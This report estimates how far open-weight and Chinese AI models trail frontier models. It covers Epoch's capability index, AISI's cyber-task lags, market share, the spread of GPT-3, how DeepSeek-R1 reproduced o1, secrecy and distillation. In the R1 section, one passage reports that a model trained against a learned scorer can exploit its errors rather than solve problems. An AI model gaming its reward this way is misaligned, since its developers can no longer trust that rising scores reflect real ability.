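The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests, or *benchmarks*, into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models eventually answer nearly all its questions correctly. The benchmark is then *saturated* and no longer separates good models from better ones.

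scaling01 explains how the index gets round this. Epoch gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together, so a model doesn't need a score on every test. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 and measures other models relative to them.

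OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that first place changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median time in first place was about seven weeks. Anthropic's six-week training delay was nearly as long as that median.

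These figures measure how long each model led, but a company's lead can last longer because its next model may take the record. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1-mini as the record holder from 12 September 2024, OpenAI's o1 from 17 December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 March 2025. So o1 led for 104 days, while OpenAI led for 200.

Some changes of leader may also be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, but Epoch's margins of error for the two overlap. Google may therefore never have been clearly ahead during the 16 days it held the record before OpenAI's o3 took it back.

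### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the daily figures.

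The result depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". To allow for uncertainty, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats an earlier leader in at least 5 percent of these trials.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had an estimated score of 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Kimi's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, so under Epoch's rule it could count as Gemini's equal. When Epoch required the open model's estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

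The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes almost seven months to advance 8 points.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, using data from January 2023 onwards. The 2026 figures are slightly larger, but the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, so they are only weak evidence that open models had fallen further behind.

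### Why the lag grows between releases

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured the lag using the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The index estimates general capability with the same family of statistical methods as the ECI (Artificial Analysis, *AI Trends*). For each major open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights.

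Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. Moonshot's model had not become any worse. The calculation is:

lag = today's date − date on which a closed model first reached the best open model's score

Until a better open model appears, the second date stays the same and the lag grows by one day every day, even if the closed developers release nothing. When one appears, the second date moves forward and the lag drops.

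Raschka's figures measure how far open models trail closed ones on the day each open model is released, which makes the gap look smaller than a daily average like Epoch's would. For example, if an open model is released 64 days behind and the next one, also 64 days behind, comes out 100 days later, the lag grows from 64 to 164 days between releases and averages 114. On release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

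Moonshot's catch-up time may be much longer than its lag. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, 31 points above Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The frontier had taken about 84 days to gain the 14 points that separated Ergo, the best American open model, from K3.1 Pro. At that speed, Moonshot would need roughly six months to gain 31 points and match Fable 5.2's score.

### Chinese models

Every model at the frontier of the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months during that time, ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI again measured the gap for each day, but counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point.

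The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The next long lead was that of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. No Chinese model had passed its score when Epoch published the analysis. By Epoch's later estimates, Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

Epoch found a seven-month lag for Chinese models and a lag of three to four months for open-weight models, although nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. The figures differ partly because Epoch applied a more generous rule to open models. The open-weight figure also includes American models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

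### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking skills alone and put it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The two ends of that range come from two kinds of test, not from a margin of error.

One of the shorter leads was measured on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task.

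The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so neither result shows how well a model would do against a well-protected company.

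In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The narrowing matters for Toner's adaptation buffer, but AISI warns that the narrowing may not last. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and the open models in the study had caught up only with earlier closed models.

Later evidence partly supports the warning. In October 2026, the best open model's score on a cyber version of the ECI matched the best closed model's score from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

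### Mozilla's estimate

Mozilla used another measure, the length of task a model can complete. The research non-profit METR tests models on tasks of different lengths, measured in human working time, and estimates the length at which each model succeeds 50% of the time. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours. Open models reached the same level about 4.4 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

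That agrees with Epoch's four months, but Mozilla's estimates of how fast models are improving are harder to accept. Mozilla calculated that the length of task models could complete doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01 estimates a doubling time of about four months in software engineering. If closed models are improving that fast, the gap is hardly closing. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

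### Why the estimates differ

A model's measured lag can vary severalfold depending on the test. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind in July 2026 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but about five months behind on the ECI. The Intelligence Index gives more than half its weight to AI agents and short programming tasks, which scaling01 considers a guide to everyday usefulness rather than general ability. If the trends at the time continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on that index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI.

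*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. That is close to the lag AISI found on short cyber tasks, but only half the lag on simulated attacks. Open models seem to do best on short, well-defined problems.

Followers have gained most in coding. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks grew moderately. The average across all 18 stayed just under five months. The post's title predicted that a frontier open-source model would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

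Followers may also train for the most popular tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost half. Epoch has noticed the same tendency. Some of the difference may instead arise because outside companies often host the open models in these tests and may run them in a way that lowers their scores.

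#### Benchmarks and their eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models. They divide that history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out tasks. For the first era they used simple tests, such as school mathematics problems and short pieces of code. Today's leading models would all do well on these tests, so their scores would show almost no gap.

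One account describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, and then others work out what it did and catch up. With each new era, open models took about half as long to match the closed model that started it. This pattern covers only three eras, which give two comparisons. The times are also for matching the first closed model of each era, which the leading companies may have improved on several times by then.

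#### Score gaps and time gaps

A small gap in scores can correspond to a long lead in time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3 percent behind US models in October, compared with 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The estimate is based on the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

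Converting those scores into time requires knowing how quickly the frontier's score rises. Under Epoch's formula, if LiveBench had a slope of 0.1, the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 percent would equal 1.6 ECI points, or about six weeks of progress at the frontier. If the slope were a quarter as steep, the same difference would equal more than five months. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst cautioned that such rankings shift. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

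Score gaps also change when the test changes. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 3 to 6 points behind the leading closed ones. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same index, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5. By mid-September, Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index, and K3 scored 44, 9 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the wider gap reflects the newer competitor, but K3 had not changed.

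#### Unreleased models and scarce hardware

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, as Epoch and Raschka both note. scaling01 thinks this omission made K3 look closer to American models than it was, because American companies were probably holding back stronger models while the rules on releasing them were unclear. More thorough safety testing in the United States might hide another month of the lag. Followers have unreleased models too, but if leaders wait longer before launching theirs, the true lag is longer than the published one.

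Open weights may also be of little use to someone without the right computers. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, ran on a consumer graphics card. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that can run on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that can run on a single chip scored 23 points below.

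People with ordinary computers wait longer for frontier performance. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched it within a year. A criminal with a gaming computer may be many months behind a government or company that can run the largest open models, unless the criminal rents access to one of those models.

### Whether the lag has shrunk

| Source | Follower | Period | Lag |
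|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the strict rule |
| AISI | Open models, cyber tasks | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open models, cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
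| Epoch AI | Open models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla's estimate | Open models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The lag between closed and open models shrank between 2023 and early 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a programming benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months by December 2025.

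Epoch's three-month average for 2023 to 2025 looks surprisingly low given how long it took to match GPT-4. A generous rule for ties could explain this. Early scores were very uncertain, so an open model could count as GPT-4's equal even when the best estimate of its score was clearly lower. Epoch's data also start too late to cover the efforts to rebuild GPT-3.

Open models' lag has shown no consistent trend since early 2025. It has narrowed in coding, on the Intelligence Index and, until mid-2026, on AISI's cyber tasks. Epoch's general figure rose slightly, and Doubleword's average stayed flat. Raschka's figures for the best Chinese releases fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64, but three releases are too few to establish a trend, and the lag was back at 93 days within a month. The evidence best supports a roughly steady lag of three to seven months, though tighter controls on distillation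 might widen it.

### Customers have been slower to move

OpenAI started the market for AI chatbots with ChatGPT in November 2022, but it has had to share the business with Anthropic, which entered later. Cloutier and colleagues call the two companies a duopoly. They put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by August 2026 and credit its growth to coding and other tasks for AI agents. Anthropic could succeed without selling the first chatbot because it did well in a use that became valuable later.

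Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models accounted for about a third of real-world AI use but only 4 percent of the revenue. If both figures describe the same market, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of use.

The revenue share matches data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. The Linux Foundation reported that closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that by August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights. The revenue figures are a year older, so open providers may have gained revenue share since. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to compare models, while many large companies buy directly from an AI developer.

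Another sign of growth is that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks, because OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT and its volume may have grown by August.

Difficulty of use is a better explanation than price for why customers stay with closed models, since open ones are usually much cheaper. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers found that 79 percent used open models, but only 51 percent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, blamed the gap on a lack of mature tools and support. Shrivastava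 (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, adds that businesses find open models harder to govern.

A company that has built its work around one provider's software may stay with that provider after a cheaper model has caught up, because of the switching costs Lieberman and Montgomery describe. Mozilla found that the software around a model, which controls the model's inputs, memory and available actions, can affect performance more than replacing the model does.

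How well a lead protects sales also depends on how good the follower's model is. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, though it was only about four months behind at release. They think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If so, a lead of a few months protected closed companies' sales well in 2025 but may protect them less now.

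Meta's experience shows how a first mover can lose its users. Cloutier and colleagues regard its Llama 2, released in 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. Three years later, eight of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Users of open weights can switch easily because they can download a rival's model and often run it on the same hardware.

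The Chinese companies may not profit much from their success. Bloomberg Intelligence says the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete in China and a price war keeps margins low. ByteDance earns the most from its chatbot app, while DeepSeek and Tencent still offer theirs for free.

### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A *moat* is a lasting protection against competitors. The researcher argued that open-source developers were catching up quickly and cheaply, and that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

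The technical forecast has been fairly accurate. No model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for more than a few months, and open models have stayed within about half a year of the frontier. Google's own position has weakened on some measures, and scaling01's Intelligence Index trend lines for July 2026 put the company behind the leading Chinese developers.

The memo was less accurate about who would catch up. It was very optimistic about small models that individuals could adapt on modest hardware. But the strongest open models now come from well-funded companies, and K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a hobbyist's computer.

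The memo's commercial forecast has been wrong so far. Three years later, customers were paying Anthropic alone at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, although they could download free models that were only a few months behind. But the forecast applied only if free models were about as good as paid ones, and for the most valuable work that may not have been true until 2026.

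## Rebuilding a result from publications, and whether secrecy slows it

A follower can catch up without using its rival's model, such as by working from published papers or hiring people who built the original. Secrecy blocks some of these routes better than others, and it does not slow a rival that was already pursuing the same idea.

### Ways to catch up without the rival's outputs

The most direct way to rebuild a result is to replicate a known model. Meta did this with OPT-175B, a language model it released to researchers in May 2022. It had 175 billion parameters, the same number as OpenAI's GPT-3, and Meta meant it to perform about as well. More often, developers make a modest change to a published method, because a better or different model attracts more attention than a copy. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, resembled GPT-3 in design but had 280 billion parameters.

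A developer that already has the chips and staff may lack only proof that an approach works. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before OpenAI announced GPT-3, but Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, recalled that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Know-how also spreads when employees leave. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) judged that improvements in training were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies, because the leading developers had become reluctant to publish them.

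Rival developers often share suppliers too. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, assembled a large public collection of text called the Pile, and Meta trained OPT-175B partly on it. Commercial suppliers may reveal more, because they know what each customer orders. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several leading developers. Google, one of Scale AI's largest customers, reportedly planned to leave because it feared Meta would learn about its research. Companies that sell training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, pose a similar risk when they serve competing developers.

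Leaks and theft can save a follower much more work. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on 4chan. Secrets about methods and equipment also leak. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Nobody knows how common such theft is, because successful thieves have reason to hide it.

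### How long it took to match GPT-3

The most detailed study of how a language model spread concerns GPT-3. OpenAI published a paper on the model in May 2020 and later sold access to it, but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, examines nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier classed seven of them as similar to GPT-3 in design and at least about as capable; the other two were clearly weaker. He consulted about 30 experts, but many of his figures are best guesses with wide margins of error.

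DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta released the first equally good model with openly available weights, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Its accuracy across 14 benchmarks was on average about 2 percent worse than GPT-3's, which only just met Cottier's threshold for "equally good".

Both figures need some correction. According to a note added to the study in January 2023, OPT-175B was very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3 overall, so 23 months is probably too short. Meta also gave the weights only to researchers it approved. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was still 90 percent confident that nobody could freely download an uncontroversially better model.

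The seven months run from OpenAI's publication of the GPT-3 paper to DeepMind's completion of Gopher. OpenAI seems to have finished training GPT-3 about seven months before it published the paper, although that is a low-confidence guess. If so, the gap between the two finished models was closer to 14 months. DeepMind did not publish its Gopher paper until December 2021. The first comparable model to be publicly announced was HyperClova, from the South Korean company Naver, a year after GPT-3.

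### What held followers back and what helped them

Computing power was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, the totals rise to $49 million and $6 million. For a typical project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but settled for a much smaller model, trained with about a sixth of the computation, largely because it couldn't get enough chips.

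Skill came next, and money could partly make up for a lack of it. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI companies had the people and equipment to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a developer could afford more mistakes, and Cottier thought that about four people would be enough if they had two years of combined experience training large language models.

Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped followers most, followed by computing power that someone else paid for, and then free software for training large models. The cloud company CoreWeave provided chips to EleutherAI for free, and French research agencies provided €3 million for BLOOM, an open model. Meta and several smaller developers built on Megatron-LM, training software that Nvidia had released in 2019.

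GPT-3's publicity came more from users than from its paper. OpenAI deliberately made the paper dull and skipped the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak until 11 July 2020, then rose sharply as people with early access posted demonstrations, especially of GPT-3 writing working software. A company that writes a cautious paper but lets outsiders try the model may therefore still give rivals the proof of concept.

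Published details mattered more to some followers than to others. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Cottier estimates that this saves a replicator about 8 percent of the computing cost, and that it saved EleutherAI about a month. Missing code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. Google and DeepMind could already do all the engineering, but they had not realized how useful a much larger language model would be or how predictable the gains from size were.

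In what Cottier calls a *diffusion cascade*, other developers publish datasets, software and smaller models that together fill in what the first mover kept back. For example, OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia's researchers later published a substitute. A first mover can't prevent this by keeping its own work secret unless other developers do the same.

Delaying publication can slow followers without stopping them. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thinks both delays probably slowed followers significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. A delay can set a follower back by no more than its own length, and by less if the follower would have tried the idea anyway. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the research behind it, another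 developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a plausible range of 1 to 18. By that estimate, even publishing nothing would have gained OpenAI less time than the cost of computing did.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed far less about o1, the first of its reasoning models. Before answering, o1 works through the problem in a long internal text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, says the company trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its charts show that o1 became more accurate with more training and with more time to think. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

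This was strong evidence that the approach could work, but OpenAI didn't disclose its algorithm, what it rewarded or which problems it used for training. It showed a few complete chains of thought as examples and hid the rest from users, who saw only a summary. Its reasons included user experience, the possibility of monitoring the model's unedited thoughts, and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that software developers had to pay for text they couldn't read.

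DeepSeek's R1 followed 130 days later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in enough detail to show what a follower had to work out for itself.

| Problem for a follower | What OpenAI disclosed | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| How to reward the model | Nothing specific | Used simple programs to check the final answer and the format |
| Which algorithm to use | Reinforcement learning on a large scale | Used its own algorithm, GRPO |
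| What to practise on | Nothing specific | Collected about 80,000 maths, coding, science and logic questions with checkable answers |
| Whether to start with examples of human reasoning | Nothing specific | Skipped them at first, then added a few thousand edited examples to make the reasoning readable |

The reward was perhaps the most important choice. A developer can train a second neural network to score each answer, but the first model may learn to exploit scoring errors instead of solving the problem. Guo and colleagues had seen this happen, so for reasoning tasks they used fixed rules. A maths answer earned a point if it matched the known solution, and a program earned one if it passed a set of tests. They left out mathematical proofs because these are hard to check automatically.

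GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, then turns these points into a training signal. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. GRPO saves memory and computation because, unlike the standard method, it doesn't train another large network to predict the reward.

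An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned from these rewards alone. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown examples. But its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, Guo and colleagues added the edited examples, rewarded the model for keeping to one language, and trained it on about 800,000 further samples before another round of reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, above the figure OpenAI had reported for o1, but 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science, below o1's 77.3.

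Hiding the chain of thought couldn't prevent this, because R1-Zero used trial and error to learn how to reason. OpenAI's outputs may still have helped indirectly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, although they say DeepSeek did not deliberately include them.

DeepSeek also had a head start, because it had published GRPO months before OpenAI announced o1, and the researcher who proposed the algorithm also introduced the rule-based rewards for maths. OpenAI's announcement may have convinced DeepSeek to spend more on this approach, but DeepSeek was already exploring it. The 130 days therefore don't measure how long a developer without that experience would have needed. Later followers had an easier task, because DeepSeek published its recipe and weights, and they could also train smaller models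 on R1's outputs.

### Why falling costs help followers and leaders

A model becomes cheaper to match over time, even if no one leaks or publishes anything about it. Pilz and colleagues use the term *compute efficiency* for the performance a developer gets for each dollar it spends on computing. It improves when chips get cheaper and when better algorithms need less computation. The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

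This has two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) described earlier for training data. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including the leader, gets more from its existing budget.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms for image recognition halved the computation needed every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. If budgets stay the same and everyone has the same methods, the follower's lag is:

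lag = log₂(leader's budget / follower's budget) × time for costs to halve

For example, suppose a leader spends $100 million on a new model.

| Follower's budget | When it can afford to match that model |
|---|---|
| $50 million | after about 6½ months |
| $10 million | after about 22 months |
| $100,000 | after about 5½ years |

After 22 months, the leader's next $100 million will buy what would have cost $1 billion at the start. The developer with $10 million will have caught up with the leader's old model but will still be 22 months behind. This would explain how a capability can spread quickly while the lag hardly changes. The rates come from image recognition, so the figures are only illustrative, but they fit GPT-3 reasonably well. At this pace, costs would have fallen about 11-fold in the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and Cottier found that the final training run was about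 seven times cheaper.

A leader can extend its lead by increasing its budget faster than its followers. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train (a lower estimate than Cottier's), while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The lead shrinks when performance on a task has a maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so cheaper training has since helped only developers who were behind.

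Secrecy matters because followers may not have the leader's methods. If better algorithms halve the required computation every nine months, a follower that learns each improvement nine months late pays twice as much for the same model. On a fixed budget, it would reach each level about six and a half months later than it would without the delay. This is a real advantage for the leader, though a follower with enough money can overcome it by buying more computation.

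### Whether secrecy has slowed followers

OpenAI has become steadily more secretive since 2019. When it announced GPT-2 in February of that year, it described the model's design, data and training, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages until November. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. One of them later said that with Nvidia's Megatron software and enough money, a high school student could do the same.

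OpenAI followed much the same policy with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, publishing the method and withholding the weights, but an open replica took almost four times as long. OpenAI released no smaller versions of GPT-3. The most likely reason for the longer delay is cost, since GPT-3 needed roughly a hundred times as much computation.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well, citing both competition and safety. Pilz and colleagues found almost none of the kinds of information about GPT-4 that OpenAI had published about GPT-2.

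| Model | What the developer withheld | First comparable model from another developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Largest weights, for nine months | Students' replica | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Weights | Gopher, not yet public | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Weights | OPT-175B, open to researchers | 23 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Weights and method | Claude 3 Opus | about 12 months |
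| o1 (2024) | Weights, method and most of the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |

Followers did not take longer to catch up as OpenAI disclosed less, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year, but secrecy may explain little of that lead, because GPT-4 also cost far more to train than its predecessors. Anthropic, which overtook it, already employed people who knew how OpenAI had built GPT-3. OpenAI said even less about how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek matched that model in four months.

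Secrecy may still have slowed followers in this comparison. There were many more capable developers in 2024 than in 2020, with much more money, so they might have caught up even sooner if OpenAI had published everything. Secrecy probably slows followers most when they have enough chips but lack an idea they could not easily find themselves, and less when a good team can discover the missing steps by experiment, as DeepSeek did.

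Other developers have also published less. Cottier predicted in 2022, with 70 percent confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average become more closed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. By the arithmetic above, learning each improvement six months late would set back a follower with a fixed budget by a little over four months, a substantial part of a typical lead. This estimate assumes the follower cannot learn the method another way. The delay also affects researchers outside the company who want to study or improve the safety of such systems.

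### Copying and parallel development

Because secrecy can delay only a copier, it matters when the follower started and what it took from the leader.

OPT-175B is a clear case of copying, since Meta set out to match GPT-3. EleutherAI copied too, using GPT-3's hyperparameters instead of searching for its own. Gopher is harder to classify because DeepMind was already building larger models. But no other developer publicly announced a model like GPT-3 for a year, which suggests that most of the later projects began in response to it. GPT-3 also came about 11 months earlier than past trends in training computation implied. However, Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but did not think its results had surprised researchers in the field.

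Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of parallel development. Anthropic kept the model's weights and methods secret and restricted access from its launch in April 2026, yet within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its result on a cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos, because it could hardly have built the model in response in so little time. Even with the GPT-3 paper to work from, Meta needed about 78 days to produce OPT-175B, a far smaller model than GPT-5.5, and another four months to publish it.

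Anthropic's restrictions kept Mythos Preview away from most potential attackers and from trailing developers that might have trained their own models on its answers. But the restrictions gave Anthropic almost no extra time before OpenAI, its closest competitor, had a similar capability, because OpenAI did not depend on anything Anthropic could have withheld.

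## Learning from a rival's outputs, and whether it can be stopped

When a developer sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, can teach a follower's model to give similar answers even if the follower doesn't know how the original was built. American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling on a vast scale. By one estimate, distillation has halved the lag between the best Chinese and American models, but the evidence for that figure is weak.

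### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the *teacher* and the model that learns from them the *student*. The follower first collects prompts that cover the skills it wants the student to learn, such as mathematics problems or requests to fix a program. It sends them to the teacher, records the answers and usually throws away the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict the answers it kept, one token at a time.

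If *x* is the prompt and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the recorded answers:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

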